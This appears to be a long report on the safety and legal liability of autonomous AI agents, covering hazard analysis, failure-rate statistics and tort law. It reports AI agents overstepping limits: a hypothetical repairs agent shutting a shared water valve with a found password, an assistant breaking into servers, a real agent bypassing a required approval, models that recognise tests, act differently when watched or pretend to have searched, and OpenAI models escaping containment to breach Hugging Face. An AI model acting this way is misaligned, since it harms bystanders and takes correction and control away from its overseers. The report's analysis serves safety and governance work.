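Vehicle engineers limit this kind of surprise by writing down an operational design domain, the conditions they designed an automated system to work in. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes two examples. A car that drives itself on motorways while a driver stands by may be restricted to certain stretches of road and certain weather, with no overtaking. The driver has to take over when the car reaches the limits of those conditions. A city vehicle with no standby driver may operate only inside a marked area for which its makers have detailed maps and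 test data.

These statements are fairly easy to write for a car because it has one job, and its limits, such as roads and rain, are things people can name and sensors can often detect. An AI agent may not have a single job. A driverless taxi and an office agent may both act alone, but the taxi only drives, while the office agent may do many kinds of work. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats generality as a separate dimension from autonomy for this reason.

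If the software firm had written that its agent was for "household leaks in buildings the customer manages", the valve job would have fitted that description. But the agent's actual environment was every message the firm had ever received and every website with a login page, and it changed whenever a new email arrived. Nothing comparable to rain on a windscreen signalled that a plumbing errand had become control of a building's water supply.

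The firm could instead have defined the domain by permissions, listing the accounts, tools and hours the agent may use and treating everything else as outside the domain. This is much easier to check but makes the agent less useful, a drawback that Burton and colleagues also note for vehicles. A repairs agent allowed only to book plumbers would have left the leak running when it found none available.

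Even a careful statement will omit things that its authors meant. Burton and colleagues call the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to specify the semantic gap, and they trace it to three causes:

- The surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe completely.
- The system itself is hard to predict. An image classifier may put the probability that an object is a pedestrian at 83% in one video frame and 26% in the next, though a person would see no difference between them.
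- People hand over decisions that used to draw on their own interpretation and ethical judgement, which nobody had needed to write down.

Training a system on examples spares designers from writing out every rule, but they must then show that what the system learned matches what they meant. Burton and colleagues think this is no easier than writing the rules.

The transfer of decisions seems to explain most of the valve accident. The manager meant "stop the leak without harming anyone", but specified only a leak and a spending cap. That would have been enough for a human plumber, who knows to warn the neighbours before turning off a shared supply. Replacing the plumber removed that check, and no one noticed because it had never appeared in any instructions. It would help to ask people who do the job now what they check without being told.

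### A hazard analysis of the repairs agent

Suppose the software firm had reviewed the agent's permissions before selling it. It would have listed every action they allow, including those a repair doesn't normally need. For each action, it would have recorded when taking it would be unsafe, when delaying or omitting it would be unsafe, and when nobody would be able to approve it. An invented version might look like this.

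| Action | Unsafe when | Nobody approves when |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | It turns up passwords or tenants' medical details | Ever: the agent can search freely |
| Book a contractor | The job needs a qualification the contractor lacks, or the visit comes too late | The price is £500 or less |
| Advise a tenant by email | The advice is wrong and the tenant acts on it, for example near wet wiring | The office is closed |
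| Log in to another system | The user did not supply the password for this purpose | The password works, so the agent has no reason to ask |
| Shut off water or power | Other people depend on the supply, or nobody can restore it quickly | The manager is away for the weekend |
| Anything else a browser allows | Unknown | Unknown |

Whoever fills in the row on water and power only has to ask who else uses the supply, without imagining a specific use such as home dialysis. The analysis also shows that the agent could reach the valve only through the mailbox and the login, so there were three places to interrupt it.

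The right-hand column deserves as much care as the middle one, because several things can stop an approver from properly checking an action. They may be asleep or on holiday, or the rules may never send them a request, as with a £400 booking. They may also have too many requests to read, or lack the information to judge them, like a manager who has never seen the building's pipework.

A person's absence is a bigger problem when the system has a deadline. In the hypothetical case that IMDA's group used, as Access Partnership summarises it, an AI personal assistant has to sign its user up for a class at midnight. It finds the usual route blocked and breaks into a cloud provider's servers. The break-in resulted from a fixed hour, an obstacle and a user who was probably asleep, all of which were predictable.

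The firm must also decide what the agent does when nobody answers. Stopping isn't always safe. Burton and colleagues point out that the specification for a vehicle without a standby driver has to cover situations in which it can't reach a completely safe state. Similarly, if the repairs agent waits until Tuesday, the flat below may flood. The firm might therefore decide, before the first sale, to make each customer responsible for naming someone who can be telephoned at weekends.

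The last row of the table is the weak one because the firm cannot list every action the agent could take as long as it has an unrestricted browser. The firm can only estimate how much it has missed.

### How regulators look ahead

Regulators have to do something similar for whole industries. In the UK, the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, how AI might change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions as well as meetings, a consumer survey and focus groups. It uses Feng and colleagues' five roles to describe what common jobs in a financial firm would look like in each.

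In the search for money laundering, an analyst acting as operator asks the AI to summarise a customer's file. An investigator acting as collaborator builds the case with the AI. When the person is a consultant, the AI sorts the alerts and proposes which to escalate. When an analyst is the approver, the AI investigates and drafts the report to the authorities, and the analyst approves the filing. When people are only observers, the AI pursues investigations and changes its own detection strategies while they watch for signs that it is going wrong.

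Laying a job out like this shows where a named person stops being involved. Mills expects few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous. He expects firms to automate routine, reversible work most and to keep stronger controls on actions that matter more to customers.

The borrowed labels can mean different things. In parts of the review, the consultant stage means that the AI recommends and a person decides. In Feng and colleagues' version, the agent is already carrying out the plan and asks for guidance as it goes. Two firms could both report "consultant" while one checks every action and the other checks few. A regulator collecting such reports would do better to ask who can stop which action, and when.

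Mills also recommends that the FCA track how firms move from operator and collaborator uses towards approver and observer ones. Forecasts in this field go out of date quickly. He counted more than 20 new frontier models between starting work in late 2025 and publishing in July 2026.

Singapore's approach relied more on a story. Between March and May 2026, the more than 20 members of IMDA's group traced the midnight booking through everyone involved, asking how each party might make a mistake. The group named three developments that any legal framework should allow for:

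- Agents are gaining broader access, including control of a user's whole device.
- Agents from different companies will deal with one another, which may produce behaviour that none of the companies planned.
- People will supervise agents through less visible interfaces than a chat window, which may make it harder to understand or override them.

Singapore also expects companies to assess and limit the risks of AI agents themselves, upfront. This is the first of four areas covered by its guidance on deploying agents, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*.

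Both exercises rest on expert judgement, and neither estimates how often anything will go wrong. They are still useful to a designer, who can lay out each job role by role, as Mills does, to see where checks disappear. The designer can then follow one bad night through the supply chain, as the Singapore group did, which better shows what an agent might do without those checks.

### How long agents run alone

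The best public evidence on actual use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

The 45-second figure is useful for designing a screen for users, but the long runs matter more for assigning responsibility. A company whose agents do 10,000 stretches of work a month would have about ten at or beyond the 99.9th percentile in length.

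Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions that agents took through its public interface for other companies' software. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement was less common in harder work, falling from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

These figures cover only one company's models, and software work accounts for nearly half the actions. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed them later. An agent's working time is only a rough guide to how much it does unsupervised, since a faster model does more in a minute. The repairs agent could have shut the valve well within the median 45 seconds.

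The size of a delegated task is easy to mistake for the time an agent works unattended. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled individual users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, had given it at least one task that, by a model's estimate, would take a person more than eight hours. The agent may have finished in a fraction of that time, or stopped along the way to ask questions.

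### Why the map goes out of date

A map drawn before release describes the product as released. Suppose the software firm had launched its repairs assistant with access to the mailbox and permission to draft bookings for the manager to confirm. In spring the firm adds a browser so the agent can compare plumbers' prices. In summer the manager, tired of confirming £80 call-outs, lets the agent book anything up to £500. By autumn the manager has approved 200 sensible requests in a row and switches off the remaining confirmation prompts.

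Each change is reasonable, and nobody decides to give the agent control of a building's water. The old password was already in the mailbox, but it becomes dangerous only when the agent gets a browser. By then, the people who assessed the mailbox may have moved on to other work.

New tools are the easiest of these changes to catch, because somebody has to install them. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state an agent's maximum level of autonomy, which developers would have to renew when the agent's tools or surroundings change. Even moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could invalidate its certificate.

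Users' habits are harder to see than a system's default settings. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Anthropic found that people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. A designer who relied on the default and wrote "the user approves every action" would have been wrong about many sessions.

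Anthropic thinks experienced users are still paying attention. They interrupted the agent in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that they had switched from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. That may work well for code, where a programmer can often restore the previous version. Watching is a poor substitute for prior approval when the harm falls on someone the user cannot see or follows within seconds, as with the valve, which was already shut by the time anyone could have interrupted.

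An agent's behaviour can also change as its interactions with its surroundings accumulate, even if no one has altered its settings. Reed and colleagues call this "runtime behavioural drift". Mills wants firms to keep testing after deployment and to have controls that detect when a system leaves its expected bounds.

The map needs an owner who is obliged to redraw it whenever the system gets a new tool, a new model or wider permissions, or when there is a change in how often people approve its actions without looking. The software firm can see most of these changes in its own records, but it may not want to look. Reed and colleagues warn that close monitoring creates evidence of what a company knew, whereas a company that monitors little can plausibly plead ignorance. A regulator could reduce the temptation not to look by penalising firms that fail to keep their maps current, even if no one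 has been hurt.

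## Estimating how many situations testing has missed

The last row of the repairs agent's hazard table covered everything else a browser allows, and the software firm could write only "unknown" in it. The firm can use testing to estimate how often unlisted situations will come up and to put an upper limit on how often the agent will do harm, but not to identify what those situations are. Before the agent goes on sale, somebody has to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after testing and safeguards.

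### Four kinds of situation

Car makers have a standard for this problem, ISO 21448, which covers vehicles that cause harm even though no part has broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the standard, gives examples such as a system that misperceives its surroundings or makes decisions people don't expect. The valve accident was of this type, since the agent worked as its makers had built it.

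The standard sorts situations into four kinds, by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The repairs agent would have examples of all four.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Booking a plumber for £80 | Booking two plumbers for one job, which the firm tested for |
| **Unknown** | A tenant reports a leak in Welsh and the agent copes | The agent finds an old password and shuts a shared valve |

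Engineers try to shrink the unknown unsafe group. If a tester discovers that the agent would use old passwords, that situation moves into the known unsafe group, and blocking such logins then makes it safe. However, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (2024) points out, the size of a group reflects how many situations it contains, not how risky they are, so one common situation can matter more than a thousand rare ones.

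Engineers can assess known situations one at a time, but the standard requires statistical tests to show that unknown ones pose little risk. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no way to measure how many hazardous situations there are or how often they occur. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adds that the standard assumes engineers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. This assumption is questionable for cars and even more so for AI agents that can use a web browser.

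### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the firm gives its agent 10,000 tasks, drawn at random from the kind its customers will set, and none of them ends in harm. The failure rate might be zero, or the firm might have been lucky. A short calculation called the rule of three limits how lucky it can plausibly have been:

1. Let *p* be the chance of failure on any one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
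2. Find the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time: (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Take natural logarithms of both sides: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *p* is about 3/*n*.

A test that finds no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*). With no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. For 10,000 clean tasks the bound is 0.03%, which would allow up to 300 failures a day in a system that handles a million tasks a day. The true number may be far lower, but the test cannot show that.

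To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the firm would need to complete three million tasks without a failure. If one of them failed, the bound would rise to about 1.6 a day.

The best-known use of this method is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND on how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of just putting an upper limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

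By the same arithmetic, common harms need much less testing. Reported injuries were about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so roughly four million miles without an injury would have been enough. A firm can often test for an agent's frequent, minor failures and still have almost no evidence about its rare, serious ones. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed the proposals for reducing the mileage needed to test cars and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads.

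### The chance that the next case is new

The rule of three counts only failures, but the test records also show how varied the tasks were. If the agent was still meeting new kinds of situation at the end of testing, it will presumably meet more in use.

While breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. That chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. The reason is that if you shuffle all the test records and turn them over one by one, the last record will be of a new kind only if no other record matches it. The chance of that is the share of records that have no match.

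Suppose the firm has records of 50,000 tasks, and 120 kinds of situation appear in them exactly once. The estimate is 120 divided by 50,000, or 0.24%, so about one task in 417 will involve a kind of situation that isn't in the records, at least at first.

Most new situations will be harmless. *STADS* (2018), which applies this estimate to software testing, therefore treats the chance of a new kind of behaviour as an upper bound on the chance of discovering a new vulnerability. The bound holds only if a failure always looks different from what came before. If the firm sorts its records by what the customer asked for, the valve job goes under "leak, out of hours" along with hundreds of uneventful bookings, and the estimate misses it. The firm would do better to sort by what the agent did, including which systems it logged into.

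The choice of categories can also change the estimate greatly. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, studied recordings from wearable motion sensors. Sorting one dataset by activity gave 14 categories, but adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. With even finer categories, they estimated that about 95% of real use fell into categories with fewer than five examples. A firm can get a reassuring figure by choosing broad categories, so anyone relying on the figure should ask to see the categories behind it.

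The estimate has a margin of error too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formal guarantee that, with 50,000 independent tasks, the estimate is within about 2.3 percentage points of the true figure at 95% confidence. The firm's estimate is 0.24%, so the true figure could be as high as about 2.5%. The actual error is usually much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold however the situations are distributed, but an insurer may want the guarantee.

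Good-Turing doesn't tighten the bound on failures. Suppose none of the 120 one-off tasks ended in harm. By the rule of three, up to 2.5% of new situations might still be harmful. Since new situations make up an estimated 0.24% of future tasks, harmful ones might make up as much as 0.006%. The firm would have got the same figure by applying the rule of three to all 50,000 tasks. It can use Good-Turing to estimate how much of the agent's future work will fall outside anything the testers have seen, and whether more testing is likely to turn up something new.

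### When the assumptions fail

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, that the environment and the model stay the same, and that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. All of these assumptions are questionable for AI agents.

The bound assumes that tests are independent. A firm might reach 10,000 tests by running 100 prompts 100 times each. If failure depends mostly on the situation, the firm has tested only 100 situations, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. Repeating a prompt helps catch failures that happen only occasionally, and *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to choose the prompts most worth repeating. Failures in use may also cluster, because hundreds of property managers may run the same agent over the same holiday weekend.

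**A stable environment.** Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may reflect changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions, but a customer would have experienced it either way.

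The rule of three assumes an unchanged model, so strictly the count starts again with each new version. Williams and colleagues found that hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, then fell to 17.8 with GPT-5.2. A clean record for last year's model is some evidence about this year's, but the rule can't be used to calculate how much.

When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests, it identified at least 98.9% of the conventional tests and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. It could often recognise tests by their format, such as questions that read like an exam. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it, but GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people were overseeing it in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.12% in real use. If a model is more careful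 when it thinks someone is checking, even a million tests without a failure may reveal little about its behaviour in use.

### Newer ways to estimate rare failures

Recent methods try to get more information out of each test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) run each prompt many times to find its small chance of producing a bad output. They then fit a line through the ten riskiest prompts and extend it to predict the risk of the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy is useful for spotting a problem before release, but a tenfold error is large for an insurer.

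Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the rate of a rare failure by making it more common, measuring it, and working back to the original rate. They compare a model before and after safety training, then shift it in the opposite direction to that training until it fails often enough to count. Using about 1,000 labelled runs and a scan that needs no labels, they estimated failure rates as low as about one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. They tested the method on one small model writing short pieces of code, and it needs access to the model's internal probabilities, which the software firm may not have.

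These methods can estimate failure rates that ordinary testing cannot, but someone must first specify which failure to look for. For example, a tester must think of stray passwords before using these methods to estimate how often the agent uses one.

Williams and colleagues propose a method that comes closer to finding failures nobody has listed. They take real conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write another. An automated audit then searches the results for unfamiliar misbehaviour, and graders estimate how common each kind will be. After release, the researchers check these estimates against real use.

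In a retrospective test, the audit would have caught GPT-5.1's new habit of using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. But the forecast for the same habit in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation didn't match the real system closely enough. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. They did better where rates had changed substantially.

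Testers also need more data to find a failure they aren't looking for. With about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would give a bound of about 0.0004% for a failure that testers could recognise on sight. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, seven times as high, because they assumed that the audit would need ten examples to detect a pattern reliably. They also warn that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

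Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change things outside the conversation. The researchers used another model to imitate the responses of an agent's tools, drawing on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using its coding agent. When the imitating model had enough background information, a model trying to tell the imitations from real records was right about half the time, no better than guessing. A building's plumbing would be harder to imitate than a code repository because nobody keeps a copy of it.

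### Putting the number to use

A bound on the failure rate is most useful to someone who must pay for failures, such as an insurer. Suppose the software firm's agent will handle 200,000 tasks a year and has completed 50,000 realistic test tasks without harm. The bound of 0.006% allows up to 12 harmful failures a year. If each cost £20,000 on average, the expected cost would be at most £240,000 a year, or £1.20 a task. An insurer could start from that figure, instead of guessing or refusing cover, and lower the premium as the agent completes more tasks without harm.

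Reserves have to cover a bad year as well as an average one. If the true rate were at the bound and failures were independent, fewer than one year in twenty would bring more than 18 failures, so £360,000 (18 failures at £20,000 each) would usually be enough. But failures would not be independent if one update made every customer's agent start shutting valves on the same weekend, and the cost would then far exceed the reserve. The bound also does not account for how severe each failure is, and a single death could cost far more than £20,000.

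The parties can also find from this number that a risk is too large to assign to anyone. ISO 21448 requires engineers to set an acceptance criterion, a level of risk they can justify, before testing. In the standard's example, automatic emergency braking must not brake by mistake more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Traffic statistics supply the human rate, but probably nobody has counted how often caretakers cut off a neighbour's water, so the parties would have to choose a limit themselves, perhaps one serious injury in ten years.

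At 200,000 tasks a year, that limit is one failure in two million tasks, and showing that the agent meets it would take six million tests without a failure. If the firm can't run them, it can't show that the risk is acceptable. If it also couldn't pay for a serious injury and no insurer will cover one, holding it responsible gives the patient a claim it can't pay. The firm would then have to find a partner able to bear the loss, make the agent less dangerous or keep it off the market, whoever the law says should pay. It could make the agent less dangerous by blocking logins with passwords the customer never supplied, which would cost far less than six million tests.

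## Deciding which unforeseen harms the law treats as foreseeable

A software firm that has calculated that its agent might do harm up to 12 times a year can hardly claim in court that it foresaw no harm. It may still truthfully say that it did not expect the particular injury, who would suffer it, or how it would happen. Whether that argument succeeds depends on what the law expects a defendant to foresee. Injured strangers usually sue in negligence, where a claim can fail on foreseeability alone.

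### Three questions about one accident

IMDA's working group separates three questions that people tend to treat as one when they call an accident unforeseeable. The table applies them to the closed valve.

| Question | What it helps to settle | The closed valve |
|---|---|---|
| Could the firm have foreseen some harm to people like the claimant? | Whether it owed them a duty of care | Probably yes, because repairs in a shared building often affect neighbours |
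| Could it have foreseen this type of harm? | Which losses it must pay for | Yes if the type is "physical injury", doubtful if it is "interrupted dialysis" |
| Could it have foreseen how the harm came about? | Usually nothing | Perhaps not, but the old email and the password make no difference |

Courts usually don't ask whether the defendant could have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen, because of *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 House of Lords decision. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, a lamp fell down the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded and burned him badly. The workers could not have anticipated an explosion, but anyone who leaves paraffin lamps where children play can anticipate burns, and the judges held that this was enough for liability.

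Claimants do not have to show that the defendant could have predicted every step that led to the harm. This rule makes sense because almost any accident is unpredictable if you describe it in enough detail. Without it, a machine's owner would be least likely to be held liable when the machine did something bizarre.

One view in the Singapore group was that the same rule covers most surprises from AI agents. Suppose a company sets an agent to trade on its behalf, and the agent steals from other users' accounts. The company had good reason to expect that trading would sometimes lose money, even if it had no reason to expect theft. On this view, the theft is only how a foreseeable financial loss came about, so it does not excuse the company.

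One complication in the example is that the theft cost strangers money, whereas bad trades mostly cost the company and its clients money. The strangers would still have to show that the company should have had people like them in mind, which is the question about duty. The group also accepts that the type of harm can be hard to distinguish from the manner in which it happens.

A lot therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the type of harm. The group's examples, "financial loss" and "physical injury", are very broad. If the court used descriptions that broad, the dialysis patient would probably succeed on this point, since a repairs agent could obviously injure someone, for instance by giving a tenant bad advice about wet wiring. The software firm's lawyers would argue for a much narrower description.

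The baker's lost trade was foreseeable to anyone who thought about a shop losing its water, but English courts rarely make a careless defendant pay a stranger for purely financial loss.

### Whether unpredictability is itself foreseeable

Some members of the Singapore group proposed a shortcut. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone who builds or uses AI agents knows that agents sometimes do things nobody planned.
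2. How much autonomy an agent has is a choice. Somebody decided, for example, to give it a web browser.
3. Whoever makes that choice, knowing what agents are like, foresees that there will be surprises and accepts the risk.
4. They cannot then escape liability by saying that a particular action surprised them.

This argument is close to a legal version of Porter's view that people answer for tasks they hand over. Its first two steps are hard to dispute, but it is harder to justify moving from "there will be surprises" to liability for every surprise.

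The group replied that legal foreseeability applies to a defined type of harm, and "something unexpected" is not a type. Its story about the midnight class booking shows why a limit is needed. The personal assistant breaks into the cloud provider's servers, causing extra downtime and exposing other customers' documents, and some of those customers then become victims of identity theft. If foreseeing surprises in general were enough for liability, the assistant's maker might owe money to all of these customers and to anyone harmed later as a result, and an insurer could not cap the total.

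The shortcut also covers too many people. In the group's version, everyone involved in developing, deploying and using an agent has accepted that it may behave unexpectedly, so the property manager would be as exposed to liability as the software firm. Suppliers could encourage that reading. The imaginary company behind the personal assistant warns in its terms of use that the agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions" and that users remain responsible for them. But the warning is also evidence that the supplier expected trouble, and the patient next door never saw the terms or agreed to anything.

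The argument works better with a narrower premise, which is that a firm can foresee its agent meeting an obstacle, having nobody available to ask, and using a route that nobody meant it to use. The group heard about a real agent that did this after fixing a bug in a company's software. The head of engineering was supposed to approve the change, but he was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval and released the fix. The midnight booking and the valve accident follow the same pattern. A firm can also foresee much of what this pattern leads to, such as break-ins, exposed data and equipment that goes off at the wrong time. The firm would be liable for more than the exact accidents it had imagined, but it would still have a defence if its agent did harm in some wholly different way.

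Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* suggests deciding which harms count as foreseeable by comparing the AI's behavior with a person's. If a general-purpose model causes economic or emotional injury by behaving much as a serious human wrongdoer would, courts should allow a negligence claim. They should also borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, under which a product's failure can itself be evidence of a defect. Logging in to a building's controls with somebody else's password closely resembles computer misuse, so even the baker might have a claim. The comparison helps less with harms that have no human counterpart, which may be the hardest to foresee.

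The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a model state law under which courts would not decide whether a catastrophe was foreseeable. A developer could not argue in its defense that its AI had acted unexpectedly.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, published on 7 July 2026, concludes that developers and deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. However, Pinsent Masons reports that much will depend on what the AI can and cannot do, how autonomous it is, and how closely people supervised it or should have.

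Freshfields' lawyers explain that in English law, a third person's independent decision can break the chain of causation between a defendant and the harm. A knife maker presumably knows that some knives end up with criminals, but the decision to stab someone is the criminal's. The taskforce treats misuse of AI in a similar way, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company failed to stop misuse that it could and should have stopped.

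An AI agent's decision also comes between the company and the victim, and in substance it resembles a human one. But there is no criminal to sue instead, so if the agent's decision broke the chain of causation, the victim might have nobody to claim from. For this reason, the taskforce concludes that the agent's decision does not break the chain.

The reasoning also explains why the exception concerns unforeseeable kinds of act, whereas the ordinary rule from *Hughes* concerns kinds of harm. This difference could decide the valve case. Injury to a neighbour is a foreseeable result of a botched repair, but the software firm could argue that no one would expect a booking assistant to take control of a building's plumbing. The patient would describe the same act as an agent using whatever access it found to finish the job, which is much easier to foresee. Even Whittaker, who sat on the taskforce's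 expert group, blurs the two versions in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, summarising the exception as one for unforeseeable harms.

According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks a company that makes a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of it. Customers can use the model in so many ways that claimants may struggle to show that anyone could have foreseen the one that harmed them. The maker of a narrow tool is more likely to be liable. For example, the developer of a program that reads medical scans may owe the patient a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for a radiologist to spot.

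The more a system does without people, therefore, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does. But it is harder to show that the developer could have foreseen a given use when the system serves many purposes. The software firm is more exposed to liability than the developer because it turned a general-purpose model into an agent for one job.

This gives the developer only limited protection, because the taskforce's point is about uses, and the problem with the valve came from the model's behaviour. If the developer's own tests had shown that its model would try any password it found, the developer could have foreseen trouble whatever business the customer was in.

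Few cases about AI have reached the courts, and judges may well follow the statement even though it does not bind them. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) expects them to find it persuasive, and Whittaker points out that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. But the taskforce is less confident about very autonomous systems than the words "highly likely" suggest. A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's view that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy without developing the existing law. It is risky to rely on a contract or an insurance policy that only works if the taskforce is right.

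### Whose knowledge counts when software acts

Foreseeability concerns what a company should have anticipated. Other legal rules depend on what somebody actually knew, and it is hard to say who knew anything when software acted alone. Vicarious liability can make an employer liable for an employee's wrongdoing even when the employer is not at fault, but Mishcon de Reya explains that it does not extend to an AI system because it requires a second legal person who is itself liable.

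The leading case on knowledge is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020 and IMDA's group discusses at length. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. It failed to update some security credentials, which cut its systems off from outside price data. A trading program belonging to the firm B2C2 then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, with no human involvement.

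Quoine argued that the trades were invalid, because a contract can fail if one party makes a mistake and the other knows about it. A program does not know things in the way the law requires, so the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered. The majority chose the programmer and asked what he knew when he wrote the program. He had not known of any mistake, so the trades stood. The minority would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have had to conclude that it was a gross error.

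The majority's test suits a program like B2C2's, which was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same result. In a sense the programmer had settled every trade in advance. An AI agent makes choices that its programmer never contemplated. Suppose the repairs agent accepts an automated quote of £4 for a £400 job. A judge who applied the majority's test would ask what the software firm's programmer knew about the quote. The programmer would have known nothing about it, as with nearly everything the agent does, so the plumber would have to do the job for £4. The group worried that companies could use this to disclaim whatever their agents do unexpectedly, since a company's position improves the less it knows about its agent's behaviour.

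Under the minority's test, the plumber could cancel because any reasonable property manager would see that £4 was a mistake. But the test creates uncertainty, because a quote of £250 for the same job might be a mistake or a bargain, and nobody would know which until a judge decided.

The group doubted that courts could rely on an agent's written reasoning as a substitute for human knowledge, because it may not accurately record how the agent reached its decision. This concern applies even to the midnight booking, where the written reasoning looks like an admission. It shows that the agent classed the break-in as high-impact and would normally have asked its user, but reckoned that she was asleep.

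*Quoine* concerned only mistakes in contracts, so it is unclear whether courts would apply it to AI agents. Firms whose agents buy and sell can avoid much of the problem by agreeing beforehand on what counts as an obvious error, such as any price less than half the usual one.

### Things likely to do mischief if they escape

English law has an older rule for dangers that somebody has tried to contain. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) describes *Rylands v Fletcher*. Rylands had a reservoir dug to supply a cotton mill. The diggers found five blocked mineshafts in its bed, but nobody realised that they were badly filled or connected with tunnels leading to Fletcher's mine. Water broke through in 1860 and again in 1861, and Fletcher had to close the mine.

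The House of Lords held Rylands liable in 1868, though he had not known about the connection. Lord Blackburn had said in a lower court that a person who brings onto his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at his peril, and lawyers still use his wording.

Judges later softened this rule. Since *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather*, the claimant has had to show that the type of harm was foreseeable, though still not the mechanism. A reservoir owner therefore faces the same question about the type of harm as a defendant in negligence, but cannot avoid liability by proving that he was careful. Courts have also confined the rule to isolated escapes from land.

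Some members of the Singapore group found the reservoir a useful analogy for agents that behave unexpectedly, while others did not want to call AI agents dangerous things. A more basic limit is that *Rylands* concerns things that escape, whereas the software firm sold the repairs agent to deal with plumbers in the outside world. The case is a better fit for AI that its owner is trying to contain.

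### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of the company's closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Naming a responsible party in advance is of little use to a victim who cannot tell whose agent caused the harm. Hugging Face told US law enforcement on 16 July that an attacker had used an AI agent against it. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of the agent only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days afterwards.

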